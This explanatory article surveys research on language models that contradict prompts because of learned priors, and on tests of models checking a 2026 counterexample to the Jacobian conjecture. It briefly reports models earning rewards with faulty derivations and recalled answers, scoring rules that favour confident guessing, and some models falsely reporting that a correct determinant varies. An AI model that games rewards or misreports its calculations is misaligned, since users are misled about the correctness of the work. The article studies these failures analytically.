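If the context supplies 6 units, the log-odds are +2 and the probability is about 0.88. A model that always picks the likelier answer would go from always wrong to always right, so a modest change in the weight it gives the text could reverse its answer.

This is a simplification. A real model selects from many possible answers, generates its answer one token at a time, and may not combine prior and context by adding them.

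Zhang and colleagues tested whether the prior affects performance on tasks with one definite answer. They asked Llama 3 to count letters, decode shifted words and form acronyms, such as CAT from "Counter Affairs Trigram". The procedure for forming an acronym is the same whether the answer is common or rare, but Llama 3 did much better when the answer was common.

To find out where in the network this happened, they first measured the prior. They asked Llama 3 to guess a decoded word before showing it the coded one, so it could rely only on its expectations. Then they gave it the real problems and checked how each of its 32 layers ranked the possible answers. In most layers, the ranking matched the model's earlier guesses either on every question or on none.

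Next they fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on 2,000 to 8,000 examples of each task. No answer in the final test appeared in this extra training. If the test included a row of 43 letters, for instance, 43 was never a correct answer during fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Version of Llama 3 | Counting | Shifted words | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
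| Original | 11.5 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Original, told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuned throughout | 37.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Fine-tuned in the best single layer | 72.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

The instruction added in the second row contains no information about how many letters there are, yet it quadruples the score for counting. The model must therefore already have been able to work out many of the counts it was getting wrong. Fine-tuning also changed the pattern of errors. Accuracy stopped jumping at multiples of ten and instead fell as the rows of letters got longer, as it would if the difficulty of counting were the main problem.

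Zhang and colleagues included two control tasks, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a requested number of letters. The correct answers to these tasks are all such rare strings that training could hardly favour one over another. Fine-tuning helped much less on these tasks than on the others, which suggests that it mainly reduced the influence of the prior instead of teaching new skills. The comparison isn't perfect, because long multiplication is hard for other reasons, and thousands of examples probably taught the model something about every task.

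They had less success finding the right answers inside the model. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts an answer from a network's internal numbers. It did well when the same answers appeared in training and testing, but its accuracy fell to almost zero when the test answers were new. The probe had apparently learned the task itself rather than reading an answer that Llama 3 had already computed. They also tried pushing the model's internal numbers in a direction that earlier work had linked to reliance on the context, but this did not help. The case that Llama 3 had the answer but failed to use it therefore depends on how much it improved after small interventions.

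Later studies of counting did find the correct answer inside the models. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that a simple probe could recover the correct count from all five models tested, including three that output the wrong count. The two that could do the task were both versions of Qwen2.5.

Reading a number from a network does not prove that the network uses it. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a probe could read the count at every depth in six models, but changing the internal count changed the answer in only three of them. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they reread the text and undid the researchers' change in 38 of 39 cases.

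### Recall against the prompt

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the running list:

$$x^{l}=x^{l-1}+a^{l}+m^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the list after layer $l$, and $a^{l}$ and $m^{l}$ are the contributions of attention and feed-forward processing. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) summarises a common view that facts learned in training are stored mainly in the feed-forward parts, while the model uses facts from the prompt through a learned copying process called induction. In induction, the model finds an earlier place where similar words occurred and repeats what came next.

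*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) set these processes against each other with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Training favours "Apple" as the next word, but the prompt favours "Google".

The researchers used two methods to trace the competition between Apple and Google. A transformer normally multiplies the list from its last layer by a fixed matrix, which gives every possible next token a score. The first method, the logit lens, applies the same matrix after an earlier layer to get the scores for Apple and Google at that point. Zhang and colleagues also used this method. The second method scores each part's contribution separately, which is possible because each layer only adds to the list.

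The second method tests cause and effect. Each attention part contains several heads, units that determine how strongly to draw on each earlier token. Ortu and colleagues multiplied some of these strengths by five and checked whether the answer changed.

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, favored the prompt's answer, such as Google, over the learned answer, such as Apple, in 96% of cases. Google's lead appeared only after the early layers. Two attention heads near the end accounted for about 70% of the reduction in Google's score. They read the word Google in the prompt and lowered its score, without directly raising Apple's. Strengthening their attention to that word increased the share of learned answers from 4% to 50%.

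Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the original study's main findings for GPT-2 small and for Pythia 6.9B, a larger model that the study had also tested. But the result carried over poorly to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where changing the most influential heads raised the share of remembered answers only from 15% to 22%. They also found that replacing the unfinished sentence with a question affected GPT-2 small about as much as changing its heads. When GPT-2 small appeared to follow the redefinition, it was probably often just repeating a sentence from earlier in the prompt.

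*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed a simple division between "memory heads" and "context heads", so that removing one group would make a model rely more on the other source. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the roles were not fixed. They took the four context heads in a small Google model that had the most influence when a prompt made a false claim in one sentence. When a coherent paragraph supported the claim, two of the four had the opposite effect.

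Changing more heads at once did not always help more. In one test, changing the best head raised the probability of the intended answer from 3% to 12%, and changing the best three raised it to 24%, but changing the best ten raised it to only 14%. What a head does depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so there may be no single change that makes a model rely on the text.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that the logit lens is less reliable in early layers. Like most of this research, it intervened only on attention heads, not on the feed-forward layers, where much of the remembered knowledge may be.

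*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) is a broader study that gave 31 models false statements about capitals, authors, companies and similar subjects. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, though this varied considerably between model families. In every family, the remembered answer and the one in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network, which agrees with the earlier work.

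Other expected patterns were less consistent. If frequent exposure strengthens the prior, models should give the remembered answer more often for countries that people often write about. That held for 17 of the 31 models but not for Qwen3 32B, the largest one tested. Rewording the question could have a far larger effect than these other factors. In Qwen3 14B, the rate of remembered answers differed by as much as 95 percentage points between a prompt beginning "Of course" and an ordinary question.

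Small models sometimes seemed to follow the prompt only because they had not learned the correct answer. Even without a misleading statement in the prompt, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test. Similarly, a model that follows a new definition may do so only because it does not know the old one.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* measures the strength of the prior in a way that can be compared with the log-odds illustration. Models that almost always followed a lone contradicting statement did so less often if they had already given their own answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then followed it 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%. Models that had already answered were also less likely to accept the statement when its subject was more famous. A hundredfold increase in views of the subject's Wikipedia page lowered the log-odds of acceptance by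 roughly 1.7 to 2.3 units across the five models tested. Without an earlier answer, fame had little effect on four of the models.

This may matter for mathematics, because a model that starts its working by recalling a standard theorem puts its own expectation in the context and may then give less weight to a definition that departs from it. This is a guess, since the experiment used facts about things like films and books.

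Another reason to be careful about applying these studies to mathematics is that a mechanism for copying words may explain only a small part of how a model applies a rule. In the iPhone example, the model can answer "Google" by copying the word from the prompt. But if + means multiplication, the answer to 5 + 4 is 20, which appears nowhere in the definition, so the model has to apply the rule, perhaps many times in a long proof.

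### Habits formed on standard problems

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The models attempt many problems, and training makes whatever they did in successful attempts more likely in future. If success depends only on the final answer, a model can get the same reward for applying a remembered rule as for reading carefully.

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) argues that rewarding correct answers favours the remembered rule, because a model that already knows the rule has almost nothing left to learn. On ordinary problems, applying the remembered rule and applying the rule in the prompt give the same answer, so they earn the same reward. The paper tells them apart by changing the order of operations so that addition comes before multiplication. Then 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14, and a model that applies the usual rule gets it wrong.

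There is some evidence that models can earn rewards through recall. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), researchers asked models for answers without any working. The correct answer was among the 64 most likely candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the collection. In such cases, a model can write a faulty derivation, give an answer it recalls, and still receive full marks. The result could partly reflect the large number of candidates allowed and the few plausible answers to some problems, but the paper argues that these explanations do not account for all of it.

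The most direct evidence of rigid habits comes from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, the source of the infertile rabbits example. Its test contains 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. The mathematics problems came from AIME, an American school competition, and MATH500. A language model proposed five changes to each of 220 original problems, and another model and a human checker removed altered versions that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original.

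The researchers wanted to distinguish misunderstanding a condition from understanding it and then ignoring it. They had a language model judge whether the start of each solution took account of the stated conditions, and counted only the solutions that did. The table gives the percentage of these with the right final answer, first without long reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
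|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning off and on | 46 → 24 | 55 → 27 | 74 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V3 and its reasoning version, R1 | 55 → 49 | 61 → 49 | 66 → 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 58 → 57 | 42 → 40 | 80 → 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off and on | 59 → 50 | 57 → 56 | 70 → 69 |

Qwen3 did far worse with reasoning turned on, while Gemini barely changed on two of the three sets. Long reasoning therefore does not always make models rigid, even among those from 2025. Most of the AIME figures also have reported uncertainties of about 7 or 8 percentage points, so the smaller gaps there are weak evidence of a real difference.

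The table gives only limited evidence about reinforcement learning. Qwen3 has the same training whether its reasoning is on or off, so that comparison shows the effect of writing long working. DeepSeek V3 and R1 had different training, but the gap between them was smaller. The researchers acknowledge that they did not find out which part of reinforcement learning, if any, causes the problem.

They describe three ways in which models went wrong: giving a plain condition several complicated interpretations, considering only part of the instructions, or deciding that the question contained a mistake. For example, when a prompt stated that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving a stack of discs, a model took this for a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. Suspecting a mistake can be sensible, but it does not explain most of the failures. A hint that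 the problems contained no typing errors and should be solved as written raised Qwen3 32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 33% to between 38% and 45%.

To track how solutions went wrong, the researchers compared each paragraph of a model's working with reference solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs looked more like the original solution than the altered one, then dropped sharply. In wrong answers, the resemblance to the original solution grew as the working continued. This is consistent with a model gradually falling back on a familiar method, but a model that is already stuck might also turn to one because it has nothing better.

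Stopping Qwen3 32B after 2,000 tokens of working raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33% to 54% but lowered its score on the originals from 75% to 31%. The long working that leads the model to wrong answers on altered problems also lets it solve the hard ones.

A model's written working doesn't show everything that influenced its answer. When Wu and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, accuracy rose sharply, but only about 20% of the models' responses mentioned that the answer had been provided. The working may therefore appear to follow the new conditions when the model relied partly on a remembered solution, or the reverse.

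Long reasoning often helps. Models tested by Avena and colleagues generally did better on counterintuitive probability problems when they reasoned explicitly. Reasoning gives a model more chances both to reread a condition and to depart from it. Song and colleagues also mention causes of rigidity unrelated to reinforcement learning, including attention spread too thinly on complex tasks and the basic training to predict the next word.

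### Rewards for a confident guess

A model can also make a confident, specific mistake without any particular expectation causing it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such mistakes to two stages of training.

The first is the initial training on text. They compare writing a correct statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is correct. Leaving out some correction terms, they prove that

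$$\text{rate of wrong statements}\;\gtrsim\;2\times\text{rate of wrong judgements}$$

A model that cannot tell true statements from plausible false ones will produce false ones, even if everything in its training text was true. The problem is worst for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

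The truth of a mathematical theorem follows from the definitions, so it is not arbitrary in this way. But a model that cannot follow the argument is in a similar position. It may be unable to tell a real gap in a proof from something that only sounds like one.

Later training could reduce such errors by teaching models to admit uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

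Suppose a model checking a proof assigns a 55% chance to the proof containing an error. If a correct verdict scores one point, and a wrong verdict or expressing uncertainty scores zero, then declaring the proof wrong scores 0.55 points on average, which is better than expressing uncertainty. If the proof is sound, the model will have confidently rejected it despite having no prior belief about the theorem. If a wrong verdict lost three points, the same guess would score 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.8 points on average, and expressing uncertainty would be better.

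At a 45% chance of error, the same incentive would lead the model to accept the proof confidently, so guessing should produce false acceptances as well as false rejections. Neither mistake would count as interference if the model would also have made it with a neutral prior.

The paper's examples concern things like birthdays, dissertation titles and spelling, so applying the theory to proofs goes beyond them. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek V3 gave three different wrong dates, even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. This shows that the model will guess, but not that the way tests are marked caused it to.

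### Which explanations have been tested on mathematics?

If models favor common answers simply because they are common, errors should depend on how often an answer appears in ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues support this for counting and simple word tasks. Answer frequency is less useful for explaining why a model rejects a proof, since "correct" and "incorrect" are both common words. It also cannot easily explain the control experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, in which letters were far easier to learn than exchanged operators, although the answers were ordinary numbers in both cases.

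Competition with stored associations explains that experiment much better, because it predicts that errors will depend on how familiar the question looks. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose calculations whose usual results models were likely to have memorised. Together with the tests on exchanged programming symbols and disguised puzzles, their experiment provides the strongest evidence from mathematics or formal rules about what causes the errors. But this evidence comes from models' answers. The experiments that looked inside networks for competition between recall and context used facts about capitals, companies and similar subjects, so the internal process in mathematics remains an inference.

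The habit-based explanation includes two separate claims. The first is that reasoning at length can make models worse at altered versions of standard problems, which the tests on AIME and MATH500 support for some models. The second is that reinforcement learning creates the habit. A proper test of this would compare the same model before and after that training, with the same amount of reasoning allowed.

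Guessing should produce errors that vary from one attempt to the next and become rarer when wrong answers are penalized. It does not explain why models return to one familiar answer more often than chance would predict. It could explain some of the other errors in altered arithmetic, where most wrong answers were not the ordinary result.

If models wrongly object to new mathematics because they recall a learned answer, they should object most often to results that contradict something well known, even when the proof is short and clear. If they are guessing instead, their objections should be most common when they cannot follow the proof, even if the conclusion is unsurprising.

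## Invented refutations, and when doubt is justified

In July 2026, a mathematician announced a short counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Language models at the time had learned from their training text that the conjecture was unsettled, but checking the counterexample took only algebra and some calculus. This made it a natural test of whether models reject sound mathematics because it contradicts what they have learned.

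### The conjecture and the counterexample

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using one polynomial for each output. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) turns (1, 3) into (10, 3). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes the map, so its inverse is also a polynomial map. The Jacobian conjecture was about which polynomial maps have a polynomial inverse.

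The partial derivatives of the outputs form a square table called the Jacobian matrix. Its determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map has an inverse on some small region around it. For the map above, the determinant is the same everywhere:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2y\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}=1$$

Every polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant. The conjecture was the converse, that a constant, non-zero determinant guarantees a polynomial inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao restates it as the claim that a polynomial map with an inverse near every point has an inverse overall.

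There was some evidence for the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians had proved it for all maps of degree at most 2, and for maps in two variables of degree up to 100 (Gao, 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*). As Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* points out, it is easy to write down a map that sends different points to the same place, or one with a constant determinant, but it was hard to find a map that did both.

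On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced such a map in three variables, which he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\[2pt] y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\[2pt] 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place:

$$F\left(0,0,-\tfrac14\right)=F\left(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right)=F\left(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right)=\left(-\tfrac14,0,0\right)$$

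An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points at once, so there is none.

The first point is easy to check, because x and y are both zero. At the second, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The three outputs are

$$-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14,\qquad -\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0,\qquad 2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0$$

The third point differs from the second only in the signs of x and y. Reversing both signs leaves the first output unchanged and reverses the signs of the other two, which are zero anyway.

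### Why the determinant is constant

The determinant is harder to check because expanding it directly produces many terms. Tao notes that a map of this degree could have a determinant of degree up to 18. About 1,300 coefficients would then have to vanish, while each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

A substitution shortens the work. For x ≠ 0, put u = 1 + xy and s = x²z. The map becomes (A/x², B/x, xC), where

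$$\begin{aligned}A&=u^3s+3u^4-5u^3+u^2+u\\ B&=3u^2s+9u^3-15u^2+4u+2\\ C&=5-3u-s\end{aligned}$$

By the chain rule, the determinant of F is the product of two others. The step from (x, y, z) to (x, u, s) has determinant x³. In the step from (x, u, s) to the outputs, the powers of x factor out of the rows and columns and together give 1/x³. They cancel, leaving

$$\det JF=\det\begin{pmatrix}-2A & A_u & A_s\\ -B & B_u & B_s\\ C & C_u & C_s\end{pmatrix}$$

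Here JF is the Jacobian matrix of F, and A_u means the derivative of A with respect to u, and so on.

To finish by hand, use c = 5 − 3u − s as a variable in place of s. Then C is simply c, A shrinks to u + u² − cu³, and B shrinks to 2 + 4u − 3cu². This change of variable multiplies the determinant by −1:

$$\det JF=-\det\begin{pmatrix}-2A & 1+2u-3cu^2 & -u^3\\ -B & 4-6cu & -3u^2\\ c & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

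Expanding the determinant on the right and collecting like terms gives

$$2+(8-8)u+(8-8)u^2+(12-9-3)cu^2+(20-18-2)cu^3+(9-12+3)c^2u^4=2$$

The determinant of F is therefore −2 wherever x is not zero. Since it is a polynomial, it must also be −2 where x is zero.

Gao explains geometrically where the map comes from. A typical point lies on three tangent lines of a suitable plane curve, so a map that sweeps along the tangents reaches that point three times. This map's determinant is not constant, but a change of variables like the one above cancels the varying factor, and the finished map still reaches a typical point three times. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) takes a more algebraic route. It starts from x + x²y + x³z as the third output, which has the same three terms as Alpöge's but simpler coefficients.

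A computer has also checked the result. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) contains a formal proof in Isabelle, a proof language comparable to Lean. The proof covers the derivatives, the determinant, the three points and the absence of a polynomial inverse. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

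### Fourteen models and one map

Soon after the announcement, a blogger gave the formula to 14 models without web access, from different companies. The user in the prompt claimed to have found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and supplied the map, the determinant and the three points. Each model answered once.

Seven models confirmed the counterexample, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Five (Mercury 2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, North Mini Code, GLM 5.2 and Laguna XS 2.1) rejected it, claiming that the determinant was not constant. MiniMax M3 reached its length limit before it answered. Claude Opus 4.8 took the counterexample for an existing one and asked for more information before giving a verdict.

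The five rejections meet the first two conditions for interference, since the formula settles the question and the models got it wrong. The third condition is that the models would have got it right with a neutral prior, and the test provides little evidence on that.

The main rival explanation is an algebra mistake. The determinant is constant only because every other term cancels exactly, so almost any mistake would lead a model to conclude that the determinant varies, whatever the model expected. For example, a model that wrote 19 instead of 20 in the last line of the calculation above would be left with −cu³. A wrong answer that matches the familiar one is a useful sign of interference in altered puzzles, but it is weak evidence here because careless algebra and a strong prior produce the same wrong answer.

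The two explanations can also work together. A varying determinant is the result a model would expect when an unknown user claims to have refuted a famous conjecture, so a model that finds one may stop there. If it finds −2 everywhere, the result is surprising and it may check again. In an online discussion of the announcement, several users described models that verified the map repeatedly by different methods. If models mainly recheck surprising results, they will catch fewer of the mistakes that agree with their expectations.

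Repeated attempts would help to separate the explanations, and the same discussion includes a few. One user asked a compressed version of GLM 5.2 several times, at two reasoning settings, and always got a wrong answer. Two users who tried Qwen 3.6 27B got opposite verdicts. Verdicts that change between attempts suggest a slip. Repeated wrong answers are harder to attribute to chance, though a model can also make the same algebraic mistake every time.

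The best candidate for interference in that discussion is an answer from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the user who posted it, the model had computed everything itself. The answer included the concession that the results, taken literally, refuted the conjecture. But because the conjecture was still considered open, the model wrote that this "strongly indicates that the displayed formula has been mistranscribed". A copying error would not affect whether the formula on the page works. As with Llama 3's decoded word, the model completed the necessary step and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from it. This is only one answer, however, and GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed the counterexample in the 14-model test.

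The blogger also tried a second prompt, in which a cat had supposedly typed the formula by walking on a keyboard. This prompt included the determinant and the three points but did not name the conjecture. The blogger reports that the models reached similar conclusions, but the published quotations suggest that two of the five models that had objected now accepted the map. Mercury 2 called the expression "perfectly consistent", and GLM 5.2 raised doubts at first but then dropped them. Nemotron 3 Ultra still denied that the determinant was constant.

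Two verdicts changed when the prompt left out the conjecture's name, but with only one answer per prompt, that could be chance. GLM 5.2 and Nemotron also recognised the conjecture without its name, so leaving the name out did little to disguise it. If the omission did change the verdicts, that would point to interference, as it does when disguising a familiar puzzle changes a model's answer.

A better control would use a second map that needs equally long algebra but is consistent with the conjecture. Such maps are easy to make by composing simple ones like (x, y, z) → (x + y², y, z), because the result always has a constant determinant and an inverse. Researchers could choose one with about as many terms as Alpöge's, mention the conjecture in both prompts, and ask many times whether each determinant is constant. If models wrongly said no more often for Alpöge's map, their expectations would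 be the likely cause. Similar failure rates on both maps would suggest that the models were making algebra mistakes.

The experiment should also include maps with one coefficient altered so that the determinant is not constant. Otherwise, researchers could not tell a model that checks carefully from one that simply agrees with the user, and some of the seven confirmations may have been simple agreement. The models would have to date from before July 2026, since later ones may have learned that the conjecture is false. Testing those later models would require a more recent unexpected result.

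### How much doubt is reasonable?

A model that hasn't seen the formula has much better grounds for doubt. Two days after the announcement, the blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) described asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and asked for a source. Claude was wrong, but this was not interference, because the question mentioned a counterexample without including any way to check that it existed.

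Claude added that mathematicians were divided on whether the conjecture was true. A model could therefore think the conjecture quite likely to be false and still doubt a particular message claiming to refute it, because most such messages are wrong even when the conjecture is false.

A short calculation shows how strong this doubt can reasonably be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that a claimed counterexample is genuine are 1 to 1,000,000. A model then runs a check that genuine counterexamples pass 99% of the time and false ones pass 1% of the time. If the claim passes, Bayes' rule gives odds of

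$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{0.99}{0.01}=\frac{99}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

After one successful check, the claim is still almost certainly false. A second independent successful check raises the odds that it is true to about 1 to 100, a third brings them close to even, and a fourth raises them to about 96 to 1.

The passes count as separate evidence only if the checks are independent. If a model misreads an exponent and repeats the calculation with the same misreading, the repetition adds no evidence, and the odds stay near 1 to 10,000 however often it tries. Working by hand, running a computer algebra program and testing particular numbers are more likely to fail in different ways.

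Some checks are also far more reliable than the one in this example. If the determinant had degree at most 18 but was not constant, it could equal −2 at no more than 18 in every million points whose coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. Suppose a model picks one of these points at random, calculates exactly and gives −2. The odds that the determinant is constant then rise from 1 in a million to at least 1 to 18. Getting −2 at a second random point raises them to about 3,000 to 1. A model that can run code could do this in seconds, so it has little reason to remain in doubt for long.

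A model working by hand could reasonably reply that it also gets −2, that this would refute a famous conjecture, and that the user should confirm the calculation with software. The five objectors instead said that the determinant varies. Because such a claim is unlikely to be genuine, a model can be justified in withholding belief, but not in reporting a false calculation. Doing so also sends the user looking for a mistake in a correct formula.

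A prompt can also change what a model attempts. In *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), the author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether this meant the related Gaussian moments conjecture might also have a small counterexample. ChatGPT produced one in four variables without further help, and Claude Fable 5 then found one in three. ChatGPT accepted a statement that contradicted its training and made good use of it. The author reports no comparison without that statement, so it is unclear how much it helped.

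### Counterexamples that hold up

People can't safely ignore models' objections to mathematics, because many are right. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes this in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his blog Xena.

For a project on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard had Claude Fable and ChatGPT write an account of group schemes, which are roughly groups defined by polynomial equations. He read the text, noticed nothing wrong, and gave it to the makers of another AI tool, who reported an explicit counterexample to one of the text's claims. The text had described a standard construction incorrectly. Buzzard was struck that the tool had disproved the claim instead of reporting only that it did not follow the argument.

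Days later, a colleague told Buzzard that GPT-5.6 Sol had found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In an ordinary group with four elements, multiplying four copies of any element together gives the identity. The model had found a group scheme of order 4 for which the corresponding statement fails. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page explanation and asked for a formal proof. Four hours later, Claude Fable had written one in 1,076 lines of Lean. In less than five minutes, he confirmed that the theorem was stated in standard terms and that the proof passed the computer's check, so he didn't have to estimate how likely it was that a chatbot had answered the question.

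Larger searches show that published theorems often need correction. In *AI reviews are the new normal*, a post on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, Gehrunger (2026) describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, and then looked for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and classified its severity.

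| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intention is clear but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The percentages in the last row correspond to 39 papers in the earlier period and two in the later one. At the earlier rate, about eight of the later papers would have had major errors, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already used AI to check their drafts. He also suggests that models may be worse at spotting errors in arguments that AI helped to write. If so, the papers may have improved less than it appears.

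The edge cases are a different kind of doubtful refutation, in which the counterexample refutes the conjecture as written but not as its author meant it. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, found many of these when they gave OpenAI's models 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried every conjecture first, then Sol Pro tried those still unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the rest. Together, the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs.

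Some of the counterexamples were extremely simple, such as a graph with one point or a group with one element. The models often said they had refuted the conjecture exactly as stated, then listed small amendments that would rule out their example. In some cases the conjecture's authors had probably taken those amendments for granted, and the prompt had asked the models to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended.

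This is close to the opposite of interference. A specialist reading a conjecture about graphs uses experience, which is also a kind of prior, to fill in unstated assumptions. A model that follows only the literal words can miss them. Not every counterexample was trivial, though. A reviewing model judged that five of the six from the last stage required a non-obvious choice, while none of those that passed review in the first two stages did.

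### How often the objections are wrong

People need to know how often a model's objections are false alarms to decide how much attention they deserve. Gehrunger's post gives no figure, and Buzzard describes individual cases. Jenne and colleagues had another instance of the same model review each solution, and about 84% of the proofs and counterexamples passed, but no experts checked them. The two instances may make the same mistakes, so the other 16% is not a reliable false-alarm rate.

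In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It produced objections to five, and he found that all five objections were correct. One concerned his own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol identified a mistake in a proof but indicated that the theorem still held. His co-author had noticed the same mistake months earlier.

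Five correct objections out of five is encouraging, but the sample is very small. If 45% of objections were false alarms, all five would still be correct about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Castillo-Ramirez also does not know how many errors the AI missed in the other papers.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms more systematically and got a much less favourable result. They tested 12 AI reviewing systems on 15 recent astrophysics papers, and 11 of those systems on 15 recent machine learning papers. They inserted errors into copies of the papers to measure detection, and measured false alarms by having the systems review the originals and then judging each objection.

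When systems built on leading models raised mathematical objections, 30% of those to the astrophysics papers and 67% of those to the machine-learning papers were clearly wrong. For general objections, such as inconsistencies between sections, 3% were clearly wrong. But with detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 also caught 76% of the inserted mathematical errors in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning.

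Most systems had overall false-alarm rates below 10%, partly because they raised few mathematical objections. Single models given only a one-sentence request for a referee report raised almost none. Detailed instructions to check the mathematics had mixed effects. In astrophysics, they lowered GPT-5.5's overall false-alarm rate from 8.7% to 3.4% but raised Claude Opus 4.7's from 1.0% to 5.2%. In machine learning, they raised the rate for all three single models tested.

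A weakness of the judging is that the group assessed mathematical objections with a program from Skepthical, its own reviewing system and one of the 12 it tested. The program used computer algebra, which is reliable for checking equations but less reliable for arguments that depend on assumptions elsewhere in the paper. The papers were also from applied fields, so the rates may not apply to pure mathematics.

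Some other tests overstate false alarms. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error, and it counts any objection that doesn't match the correction as a false alarm, even if the model has found a second error that nobody had noticed. Its false-alarm figures are therefore upper limits. The same caution applies to an earlier test on 83 published papers with known errors, where only 6.1% of the objections from OpenAI's o3 matched a recorded error.

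An objection can also be correct but unimportant. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a test based on issues in research papers, notes that models tend to confuse serious errors with harmless misprints, since either may involve only a couple of symbols.

Objections that come with a calculation seem more reliable. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that checks whether mathematical statements have been translated correctly into a formal language, partly by testing them on actual numbers. In one collection, the numerical test flagged 41 statements already labeled correct, and experts found real defects in all 41. In another, 8 of 12 flagged statements had real defects. The other four were false alarms caused by mistakes in connecting the checking program to that project's data.

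An explicit counterexample has the same advantage, because it is usually quick to test. Castillo-Ramirez notes that if someone tells him a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows him why, he can verify it in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. An objection to one step of a long proof may come without an example, and the reader may then have to work through the argument to see whether the gap is real.

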